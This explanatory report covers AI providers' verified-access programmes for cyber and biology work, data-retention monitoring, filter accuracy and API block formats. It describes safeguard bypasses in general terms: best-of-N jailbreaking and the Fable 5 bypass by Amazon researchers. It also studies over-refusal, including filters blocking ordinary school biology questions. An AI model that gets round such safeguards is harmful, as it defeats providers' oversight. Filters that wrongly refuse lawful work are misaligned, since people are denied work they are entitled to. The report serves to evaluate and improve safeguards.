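| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Separate approval | Authorised attacks and vulnerability research | As above |
| OpenAI biology | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, research purpose | Legitimate biology on general models | Usage policies; weaponisation under the earlier programme |

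### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic introduced the three cyber tiers on 6 October 2026, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. Every tier includes its strongest Mythos models, and a customer's tier determines how far Anthropic loosens the cyber filters on them.

Suppose a freelance security tester wants Claude's help to break into a hospital's booking system, with the hospital's permission. Penetration testing requires Red Team Access, which Anthropic gives only to organisations. Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two weeks, although reviews have been taking longer. She can apply for Defense Access as an individual, but it doesn't cover penetration testing. For Defense Access, Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID, may ask for a live selfie, and aims to decide within two days.

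Registering a company might not be enough. A testing firm can prove its standing with a recognised accreditation or with a recent credit, in its own name, for discovering a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A firm without any such proof needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
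- a work contract, test report or client reference from the past year

A one-person firm can't meet the third requirement, however good its tester is. Anthropic can easily apply this rule, but it measures the size of a business more than the honesty of the person running it.

Approval normally covers only work on the customer's own systems and independent bug hunting. The hospital is a client, so the tester would need a second approval to use Claude for client work. Under what Anthropic calls a managed service, she would operate the model herself and give the hospital only finished work that she had reviewed.

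Anthropic accepts exemption applications from operators for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products in which customers write their own prompts. A company that sells a security chatbot therefore can't pass its exemption on to its users. On some third-party platforms built on Claude, a user can instead ask the platform for an enrolment link and apply to Anthropic separately.

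Approved customers still face some blocks. All tiers prohibit mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may also stop some permitted security work. Because the programme loosens only the cyber filters, a hospital's approved security team would still be subject to the biology filter if its files discussed virology.

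After approval, an API customer's administrator assigns the exemption to a workspace, a separate area of the account. Red Team Access allows up to 75 people, and every administrator in the organisation counts toward that limit. A company with 70 testers and 10 administrators would exceed it, and all its workspaces would lose the exemption until the company was back within the limit.

The checks establish who the customer is more reliably than how well it protects its access. Organisations must state that they use multi-factor authentication, and those seeking Red Team Access must also state that they carry out background checks. Anthropic enforces some rules itself, such as a seven-day limit on API keys for Defense Access in its console, but it appears to rely largely on the customer's word for others, such as background checks. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow static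 or long-lived API keys, which should make a stolen key less useful.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers. SiliconANGLE reported that at its launch in August 2026, customers could use Daybreak Blue to scan code and analyse malware, but needed Daybreak Red to determine whether a newly discovered vulnerability was exploitable. Daybreak Red comes with a specially trained cyber model.

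An individual can apply for Blue but not for Red, and Blue has much less effect on newer models. In late November 2026, OpenAI used these rules for its general models:

- On GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported models, Blue reduces refusals.
- On GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, Blue reduces refusals only for users in an organisation that also has Red.
- On GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only Red reduces refusals.

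An independent researcher with Blue therefore gets OpenAI's standard safeguards on its newest general models. Individuals who apply to Anthropic do better in this respect, because Defense Access includes the Mythos models.

OpenAI has also given applicants less recourse than Anthropic. In August, OpenAI told applicants they couldn't retry or appeal after failing verification, and that its support staff couldn't explain a result. It had also removed Blue from some individuals while correcting a fault in its process, and reapplying didn't guarantee they would get it back. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

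Daybreak is off by default, so approved customers still have to switch the exemption on. They may use it only for internal work. A security company that wants to build the models into its own products must apply to a separate partner programme, which OpenAI was expanding, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse, and that it combines them with its existing cyber safeguards. That seems a fair assessment, because checking someone's identity reveals little about their intentions, and an honest company can still employ a tester who misuses the access.

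### Access for life scientists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives participants Mythos 5.1 with filters designed for professional research and development. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026. At that point only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, and the programme was invite-only, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic said it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon, but didn't say what they would have to prove.

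Anthropic also mentioned possible exemptions from its biology classifiers for a grant programme on rare diseases, but applications for that closed on 2 August.

OpenAI publishes more about its requirements. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form requires an organisation to show that its research purpose fits its institutional mission and that the applicant has the authority to apply. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health, genomics and supervised teaching. OpenAI also asks about channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by staff, and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and most customers must compensate OpenAI for third-party claims arising from breaches of the terms.

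This route covers OpenAI's general models. Organisations apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, one of OpenAI's most capable models for biology. An earlier scheme, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, gave approved institutions more detailed answers to dual-use questions, but OpenAI still blocked content associated with weaponisation.

A university laboratory could probably meet these conditions, but a retired virologist or a student working alone could not. Both companies let individuals apply for some cyber exemptions, but neither had an open application for individual biologists in autumn 2026. The difference is defensible because a company can often rebuild a damaged computer system, but nobody can recall a virus once it has spread.

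### Data retention as a condition of access

Many companies buy models under zero data retention, which means the provider discards prompts and answers after checking them, and this has made it harder to get an exception. In April 2026, the application form in Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* excluded organisations with zero retention from the cyber programme. By late 2026, Anthropic still required cyber participants to accept data retention, but it let organisations with an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models keep zero retention for internal use.

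A wider rule took effect on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models must be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers the models. Fable counts as Mythos-class, so the rule also affects ordinary business customers who aren't seeking a filter exemption. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned in June that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements for that traffic and that customers could not opt out.

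Anthropic introduced the rule because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. If a filter blocks 399 of 400 variations and the provider discards each request after checking it, the provider can't link the one success to the 399 failures. Stored records make the repetition easy to spot. They also help reveal a stolen API key, because each request may look like normal work while the overall pattern doesn't.

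By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records every access. On Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock, the stored data stays with the cloud host.

Regulated firms mostly accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says these firms would have had to notify their own customers about a new data vendor and update their contracts. Many also work under rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so review by Anthropic's staff was a problem even with strict controls. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) adds that Anthropic argued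 for keeping data for a meaningful period but didn't show that the period had to be 30 days.

Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI didn't follow, and in August 2026 it was testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

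OpenAI adds an extra layer of cyber checks for customers with zero retention, blocking individual suspicious requests as well as restricting accounts. A security company that chooses zero retention for privacy may therefore have more of its legitimate requests blocked.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its answer to the regulated firms, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September 2026. It has begun to roll out. On 23 November Anthropic opened a public beta to eligible customers, as Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, reported. The customer stores the conversations, and automated software checks them for misuse:

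1. The system transfers prompts and answers to the customer's own cloud storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies. The customer holds the encryption keys and keeps the data for 30 days.
2. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, periodically scans the stored conversations for signs of attacks, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop biological weapons.
3. If it finds something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case" that gives the kind of harm and the identifiers of the flagged conversations, but not their text.
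4. The customer's security team reads the conversations and reports back to Anthropic, which receives an alert and monitoring data but can't see the text.

The beta covers Anthropic's own platform (including the version on AWS), Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

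In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero retention for internal work. Neither arrangement loosens a filter. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company's real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic from customers with temporary zero retention, and the new safeguards only add monitoring afterwards.

The design works best when the customer is the victim. A bank has a strong reason to investigate a stolen key or an agent that has started breaking into its databases, and its staff know what normal activity looks like. The design works less well if the people who receive the alert are careless or involved in the misuse. Anthropic would know a case existed, but it would have to judge the customer's explanation without reading the conversation. The customer also has to staff the alert queue, which is easier for a large bank than for a small software company.

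## How accurate are the filters in use?

Harmful requests are so rare that even a very accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Anthropic's figures suggest that most of its customers seldom run into blocks, but people who work in biology or security run into them much more often. Few independent measurements exist, and most cover products other than the filters built into Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's platforms.

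### Why most blocks can be wrong

In Anthropic's trial, Constitutional Classifiers++ would have refused 0.05% of live traffic. Suppose that 20 of every million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches all 20 but wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. For every million requests, it would block 20 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones (999,980 × 0.0005), so roughly 4% of its blocks (20 of 520) would be correct.

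That share depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Harmful requests per million | Share caught | False-positive rate | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | All | 0.05% | 500 | 4% |
| 20 | Half | 0.05% | 500 | 2% |
| 20 | All | 0.005% | 50 | 29% |
| 2,000 | All | 0.05% | 499 | 80% |

The first and last rows describe the same filter on different traffic. Most of its blocks may be correct on a product that attracts a lot of misuse, but almost all would be wrong on a homework app. In the second row, the filter misses half of all harmful requests, yet the share of correct blocks only drops from 4% to 2%. So an operator that finds nearly all its blocked requests harmless has learned very little about how many harmful requests the filter misses.

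Test results can hide this problem. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial child-safety filter, notes that people who build alarms for computer break-ins have long known about it. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, and a filter flags every harmful prompt and 2% of the harmless ones. Of its 1,020 flags, 98% are correct. If only 20 in a million requests were harmful, the same filter would wrongly flag about 20,000 requests per million, and only one flag in a thousand would be correct.

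Probability scores have the same weakness. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, measures calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a filter is well calibrated on a test set in which half the texts are harmful, about 70% of the texts it scores at 0.70 are harmful. That score is therefore about 2.3 times (0.7 / 0.3) as common among harmful texts as among harmless ones. When only 20 requests in a million are harmful, a request with the same score has about a one in 21,000 chance of being harmful. An operator that reads a score of 0.70 as a 70% chance of harm is assuming that the provider calibrated the score on traffic like the operator's.

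Whether the filter is worth having also depends on how much harm it prevents. In the first example, it makes 25 false blocks for every harmful request it stops. Giving 25 people a weaker model's answer is a minor harm compared with helping someone make a nerve agent, but even one interruption is hard to justify if the filter only prevents a rude poem.

The arithmetic also leaves out the effects of each block. A correct block doesn't always prevent harm, because the attacker may find the answer elsewhere or might have failed anyway. False blocks also affect some users more than others. Five hundred false blocks spread over 500 people are a nuisance, but the same number could make a product useless to a team of ten toxicologists.

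The 4% figure limits what a provider can infer from a single block. A provider that suspended accounts after one block would nearly always punish an innocent customer. Repeated blocks are better evidence, although specialists doing lawful work also get blocked repeatedly.

### What Anthropic reports from live products

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said its early data showed that fewer than 5% of sessions included a fallback, in which the system hands a request to Claude Opus 4.8. This figure counts correct fallbacks as well as mistaken ones, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also predates a stricter cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added three weeks later.

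A rate per session can't be converted into a rate per request without knowing how many requests the sessions contain and how many of those fall back. If 50 of 1,000 sessions include a fallback and every session has 20 requests, the rate per request could be anywhere from 0.25%, with one fallback in each of the 50 sessions, to 5%, with every request in them falling back. The session rate therefore doesn't show whether Fable 5 blocked a larger share of requests than the 0.05% in Anthropic's earlier trial, which also covered only weapons-related content.

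The fallback rate among biology requests also differs from the rate across all requests. Anthropic's cut of about 85% in August applied only to biology-related fallbacks. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 requests concern biology and all of them fall back. After an 85% cut, 150 would still fall back. The rate among biology requests would drop from 100% to 15%, and the rate across all requests from 1% to 0.15%.

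Another 85% figure comes from the launch of Claude Opus 5 in July, when Anthropic claimed that the model's classifiers would trigger 85% less often than Fable 5's, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. On FrontierBench, the classifier trigger rate fell from 42% to 5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* lists this benchmark among its tests of coding and knowledge work, so most of the blocks were presumably false positives. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered no classifiers on the benchmark. That suits an operator with ordinary coding work, but a benchmark of legitimate tasks can't show whether a filter would stop an attack.

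Part of the drop probably reflects a looser policy. Anthropic gave Opus 5 much the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, but let customers use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

| Figure | Model and date | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% refused | Claude Sonnet 4.5, December 2025 | Requests | How many refusals were correct |
| Over 95% without a fallback | Fable 5, June 2026 | Sessions | How many requests fell back in the rest |
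| About 85% fewer | Opus 5 compared with Fable 5, July 2026 | Classifier triggers | The rate before and after |
| 42% down to 5% | Opus 5 compared with Fable 5, July 2026 | Triggers on one benchmark | The rate in ordinary use |
| About 85% fewer | Fable 5, August 2026 | Biology fallbacks | What share of biology requests still fall back |

On 1 September, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Three weeks later, it gave Opus 5.5 the same cyber policy as Opus 5, but with a "temporarily wider safety margin" while it worked on reducing false positives. An operator that upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 can therefore expect more blocks on harmless security work, even though the list of forbidden activities hasn't changed.

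To test how often Fable 5.1 blocks defensive work, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity conversations from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, which included secure coding, patching known flaws and responding to break-ins. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this traffic than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Real conversations are a better test than invented ones, but the result depends on which conversations the language model classed as defensive. The sample also reflects what people asked of older models, and users may bring harder tasks to a more capable one.

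Anthropic also reported in September that Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects over the API. Anthropic ran this test without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the figure covers only refusals by the model itself. Operators using Fable 5.1 could still see frequent classifier blocks.

Blocks can also lower a model's measured performance. Zapier, an automation company, tested Opus 5.5 on the AutomationBench benchmark without a fallback model and counted every safeguard intervention as a failure. Anthropic says the model would score higher in practice. That is true for operators that have set up a fallback, but operators without one would lose the blocked tasks, as Zapier did.

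### What counts as a false positive

Anthropic has used the term "false positive" in two ways. In June 2026 the term included harmless requests that the filter blocks on purpose, as part of the safety margin. In September Anthropic defined false positives as uses the classifier is not intended to block, and said separately that the filter would still block some benign or borderline work out of caution.

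Suppose a network administrator wants help checking her own servers for a known flaw, and the filter blocks her request because it falls within the safety margin. The block is a false positive in the June sense but arguably not in the September sense, because the filter worked as Anthropic intended. Under the September sense, a provider could widen the margin, block more people like her and still report fewer false positives.

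Anthropic's own categories don't remove the ambiguity. It trains its cyber classifiers to distinguish four kinds of use, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign, and one of the middle kinds, low-risk dual use, overlaps considerably with the safety margin. An operator that wants to know how much a filter hurts its business would do better to count every block on lawful work, whether or not the provider intended it.

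### Outside tests of Anthropic's filters

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small self-published test from June 2026, shows how concentrated false blocks can be. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, with 15 in each of eight subjects. Each question went separately to Fable 5 and to Opus 4.8 through Claude Code. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while Fable 5's filter blocked 43, or 36%.

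The filter blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but it blocked all 15 in high-school biology, including one about giraffes and natural selection. It also blocked 9 of 15 in college chemistry, 8 of 15 in college medicine and 11 of 15 in virology. None of the computer security questions triggered it.

The overall rate of 36% mostly reflects the choice of subjects. It would have been 0% with only mathematics questions and 100% with only high-school biology questions. The result is compatible with Anthropic's statement that over 95% of sessions had no fallback, since most sessions presumably don't involve biology.

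The detailed results are rough because each subject had only 15 questions. The author emphasises that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The 15 computer security questions are also too few to show that the cyber filter does not block such questions, because a filter that blocked one in ten such questions would pass all 15 about a fifth of the time. The broader finding is much better supported, because it agrees with Anthropic's admission that nearly any biology question triggered the filter at launch. Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August, so these rates no longer apply. The author warns that the classifier can change at any time, even if the model does not.

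Outsiders have also tested for misses, mostly under contract to Anthropic. Before the release of Fable 5.1, the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. According to Anthropic, the attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. If the questions were typical of such attacks, 0 out of 100 is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

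A second contractor, Trajectory Labs, sent over 6,500 requests during about 74 hours of trying to reproduce published exploits, but didn't obtain a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. A third, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and couldn't produce anything usable as a weapon. These tests were much larger than the one with exam questions, and the testers knew what to look for. However, they covered the whole system, including the model's own refusals, so they don't measure the classifier's own miss rate.

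### Independent tests of Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Many independent evaluations test standalone moderation services, which an operator calls separately from the model. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five of them: OpenAI's Moderation API, Jigsaw's Perspective API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API and Amazon Comprehend. It found that these services both over-moderate and under-moderate hate speech aimed at particular groups.

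That finding is relevant to how such classifiers tend to fail, but it can't be used as an error rate for a Gemini filter or a Bedrock guardrail, because the audit tested different products. Azure Content Moderator isn't the service that assigns Foundry's severity levels, and neither Google's Natural Language API nor Amazon Comprehend is the adjustable filter in the request path. A company choosing between the three platforms could easily see the familiar names in the audit and assume it ranks the filters on offer.

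*RealHarm* (2025) is a closer test of Microsoft's current filters. It collected conversations in which real language-model applications had failed, and ran ten moderation systems on sets of unsafe and safe conversations. The ten included Azure Content Safety and Prompt Shield, Microsoft's detector for attacks on the model. Using real incidents avoids a common weakness of invented test prompts, which may resemble a vendor's training examples.

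Some of the systems couldn't assess a whole conversation, so the researchers checked each message and counted an unsafe conversation as caught if any message triggered the filter. Applied to harmless conversations, the same rule produces more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of messages and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless conversations with 20 messages. A vendor that reports a 1% error rate per message and a customer who complains that about one conversation in five is flagged could therefore be accurately describing the same filter.

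The study dates from April 2025, and Microsoft's documentation of its defaults and controls is from December 2025 or later, so operators can't assume that the test covered the classifier version they use now. A collection of failures also can't show how often a filter interrupts ordinary work, because failures are a small and unusual part of the traffic.

There is also a gap in the evidence for languages other than English. *SITO* tested one vendor's filter, Tuteliq, in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. It reports what it describes as the first known results for such a system on Ukrainian and Surzhyk, and says that independent evidence on commercial safety filters is scarce even in English. It also found that the vendor's published evaluation covered a different version of the model, used mostly test sets made under the same direction as the training data,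 and did not measure the false-positive rate on harmless text. A company called ImproveIT Solutions commissioned the study, though as an independent assessment.

The shortage has practical causes. To confirm a false-positive rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence, a tester would have to send about 6,000 typical harmless requests and have none blocked. Measuring misses requires sending harmful requests, which can get the tester's account suspended. Any result may also soon be out of date, because a provider can change its classifier without telling the tester.

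*Safety-Flag* gives some idea of what such tests would probably find. It compares general-purpose language models used as moderators with four guard models, which are trained specifically to detect unsafe content. The general-purpose models flagged about 33% of harmless items on average, and all four guard models flagged a smaller share. However, guard models could miss more harmful content when it fell outside their documented categories.

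One example is the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools." It contains no slur, and a general-purpose model with few false alarms let it through, while two other models flagged it. A school that chose its filter only for a low false-positive rate might therefore miss this kind of abuse. Microsoft's severity levels and Amazon's confidence levels involve the same trade-off between false alarms and missed abuse, but a comparison of other models doesn't establish either platform's error rates.

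### The Fable 5 suspension

The most expensive known miss by one of these filters came within days of Fable 5's release. Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards, and it identified a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives this timeline:

- On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
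- On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government applied export controls to both models.
- On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
- On 30 June, the government lifted the controls.
- On 1 July, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platform and products.

The controls required Anthropic to restrict access for foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order would also have covered Anthropic's foreign employees (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

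Operators that had built products on Fable 5 lost the model for about 19 days, and possibly longer if they bought access through a cloud host. On 30 June, Anthropic said only that it would restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. False blocks mainly affect people who work near a forbidden subject, but this miss affected every customer, including businesses that had never asked the model about cybersecurity.

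The potential harm from the miss is less clear. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work within the safety margin.

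Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. It says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That is meaningful support, but it comes from Anthropic's own account. The government was also worried about more than the single demonstration, since Bove reports that officials feared hostile actors could get past the model's guardrails.

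Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained about the model's restrictions when it first came out.

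The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it can't be used to predict how well the classifier would do against a new one. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false blocks, so it is hard to judge whether the benefit justifies them. If programmers sent a million harmless coding requests a day and the new classifier wrongly flagged an extra 0.1%, it would cause 1,000 more interruptions a day to stop a technique that few people are likely to use.

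The benefit also depends on what happens to a blocked request. Anthropic's system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the new filter may have protected very little against the exact task in Amazon's report. The filter is useful for stopping someone who might use the same opening for something that only the stronger model can do.

Anthropic argued afterwards that the industry needs a common way to rate such bypasses. Its proposal, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scores each one on four criteria:

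- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first. A miss rate counts such a failure the same as one that opens up every dangerous ability at once, so a severity score would be a useful addition. It might also have helped in June, when the company and the government had no agreed standard for judging how serious the problem was.

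Anthropic later let customers use Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Some classifier decisions that counted as misses in June would therefore have counted as correct by the autumn, even if the classifier had not changed.

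## What does an application receive when a filter fires?

A blocked request can come back as an error, a successful response with no text, or an answer from a different model, depending on the platform. The format also depends on whether the filter acts before the model starts writing or partway through its answer.

Every API response includes a three-digit HTTP status code. A 200 means the server handled the request successfully, a code in the 400s means something was wrong with the request, and a code in the 500s means the server failed. The body of a successful response also includes a field that gives the reason the text ended. Anthropic calls this the stop reason, while Google and Microsoft call it the finish reason.

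| Platform and date of documentation | Block before any output | Block partway through an answer | Text the operator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | HTTP 200, stop reason "refusal" | The same, at the end of the stream | None, or a partial answer |
| Gemini on Google Cloud, October 2026 | A block reason in the prompt feedback | A finish reason such as SAFETY | None, because the filter clears it |
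| Gemini Interactions API, October 2026 | HTTP 400 with an error code | HTTP 400, or an error event in a stream | None of the blocked content |
| Microsoft Foundry, undated | HTTP 400, code "content_filter" | HTTP 200, finish reason "content_filter" | Usually none, or the part already streamed |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 checks, undated | The answer never starts | None described | None |
| OpenAI's cyber checks, November 2026 | Error code "cyber_policy" | The same error within the stream, for customers with zero data retention | Whatever had already streamed |

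When a filter blocks a question outright, the operator's software therefore sees a failure on Microsoft's platform but a success on Anthropic's.

### Anthropic's "refusal" response

If one of Anthropic's classifiers acts before the model produces any output, the content field is an empty list. A separate field, stop_details, holds a category code and a sentence of explanation. Anthropic may reword the explanation, so software can display it but shouldn't search it for keywords. In November 2026 the category field had these values:

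| Category | What the request might involve | Charged if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, exploits or other cyber harm | No |
| bio | Biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with building competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Copying the model's internal reasoning into its answer | Yes |
| general_harms | Another area of the usage policy | No |
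| null | No named area | No |

This list has grown since 9 June 2026, when Bricken and colleagues gave only the codes for cyber, biology and reasoning. After an outcry over Fable 5 degrading its answers about building AI models without notice, Anthropic promised that the API would give a reason for these refusals, as Willison (2026) reported on 11 June. The general code was added later.

Operators can trigger the reasoning category through their own prompts. For example, if the system prompt of the study assistant for nursing students tells the model to write out its private notes before each answer, that instruction could cause blocks regardless of what the students ask. Such wording can also appear in a tool description or in a data field named "reasoning". Anthropic recommends no substitute model for this category and advises operators to change the prompt instead.

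When an answer streams, the stop reason is null in the first event and is set only in a later event called message_delta, according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* (November 2026). A user may already have seen part of the answer by then. If a filter stopped the answer, Anthropic tells operators to treat that text as incomplete and discard it.

A block can also affect later turns, because the request that triggered it stays in the conversation history and sending that history back unchanged leads to more refusals. Anthropic says operators must remove or rephrase that turn, or clear the history, before continuing.

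When an operator submits a batch, which is a set of requests to be processed later, a blocked request still returns a result of type "succeeded". If the study assistant's developers generate 10,000 flashcards in a batch and the classifiers block 200 of them, all 10,000 results have that type, and only the stop reason identifies the 200. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle, according to Anthropic's guidance.

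Claude models on Amazon Bedrock use the same format, but the sample responses differ slightly. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, from June 2026, shows a block with empty content and one output token, while Anthropic's sample shows zero output tokens. Software that recognises blocks by a token count of zero might therefore work on one platform and fail on the other.

### What a blocked request costs

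In June 2026, Anthropic didn't charge for requests blocked before any output or count them against the operator's rate limits. On 24 September it resumed charging for three categories, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Blocked requests now count against rate limits too. If a block comes partway through an answer, the operator pays for the input and the output already streamed, whatever the category.

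Suppose a research tool sends Fable 5.1 a question and a scientific paper, totalling 50,000 tokens. The model costs $10 per million input tokens, so if the classifier blocks the request as biology, the operator pays $0.50 and receives no answer. A thousand such blocks a month would cost $500. The same requests would cost nothing if the classifier labelled them "cyber".

Anthropic says that it charges for these blocks to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose the categories where it measures low volumes of false positives. Charging does make it more expensive to try thousands of variations on a forbidden prompt. But a low volume of false positives in biology is surprising, given how much lawful research the filter deliberately blocks. Anthropic is probably using its narrower September definition of a false positive, which counts these deliberate blocks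 as correct even when a virologist has to pay for them while doing legitimate work.

### Google's two formats

Gemini on Google Cloud reports blocked prompts and blocked answers in different fields. In October 2026, Google listed three block reasons for prompts. PROHIBITED_CONTENT usually means child sexual abuse material, BLOCKED_REASON_UNSPECIFIED means the reason is not specified, and OTHER covers everything else.

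For answers, the finish reason identifies the type of filter:

- SAFETY means that one of the adjustable filters stopped the answer.
- SPII means that the answer contained sensitive personal information.
- PROHIBITED_CONTENT has the same meaning as it does for prompts.
- RECITATION means that the answer may have repeated existing source material.
- OTHER covers any remaining reason.

An application may receive OTHER for reasons unrelated to safety. Google says in its description of the code that the API doesn't support every language, so a question in an unsupported language may be one cause.

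After a SAFETY stop, the response omits the text but still includes the scores, so an operator can see which threshold to loosen. In one of Google's examples, a developer instructs the model to be "as mean as possible" and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. With every filter at its strictest setting, the program prints "None" instead of an answer. The ratings show that the harassment filter blocked the answer, with a probability score of 0.72 and a severity score of 0.31. The probability scores for the other three categories were close to zero.

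Google's newer Interactions API, part of the direct Gemini API, treats every block as a failed request. In October 2026, it returned HTTP 400 with one of four error codes, whether the filter had blocked the input or the answer. The codes "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" and "blocklist" apply only to inputs. The fourth, "safety", can apply to either, so an operator who receives it can't tell which one was blocked.

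An HTTP 400 is much less likely to go unnoticed than an empty field. But the error in Google's example contains only a code and a general message, with no harm category or scores, so blocks may be harder to diagnose after an operator moves to the newer interface. In a stream, the block arrives as an error event. If the request runs in the background, its status changes to "failed" and the code appears in a list of errors.

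### Microsoft's errors and annotations

When Microsoft's filter blocks a prompt, the call fails with HTTP 400 and the code "content_filter". Microsoft's undated overview gives the error message as "The response was filtered", although there is no response yet. The error's "param" field correctly identifies the prompt.

If the filter blocks the answer, the call succeeds with HTTP 200 and the finish reason is "content_filter". A non-streamed response usually contains no text, though a long one occasionally contains part of the answer. In a stream, the user keeps the segments that arrived before the block, and the last segment contains the finish reason.

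One call can also return both filtered and unfiltered responses. If the writing assistant for crime novelists requests three versions of a scene, each version has its own finish reason. The filter might remove the goriest version and let the other two through.

Microsoft can also return its grades with the response as "annotations". Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* (undated) lists a severity level and a "filtered" value of true or false for each of the four harm categories, with separate results for the prompt and the completion. A violence grade of "low" with "filtered" set to false means the classifier found some violence but let the passage through. The optional detectors report only whether they detected something and whether they filtered it, except that the detector for personal information also reports whether it redacted any.

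If the filtering system fails to run, the annotations contain the code "content_filter_error" instead of grades. In Microsoft's example, the finish reason is ordinary, so only the annotations show that the system did not check the text.

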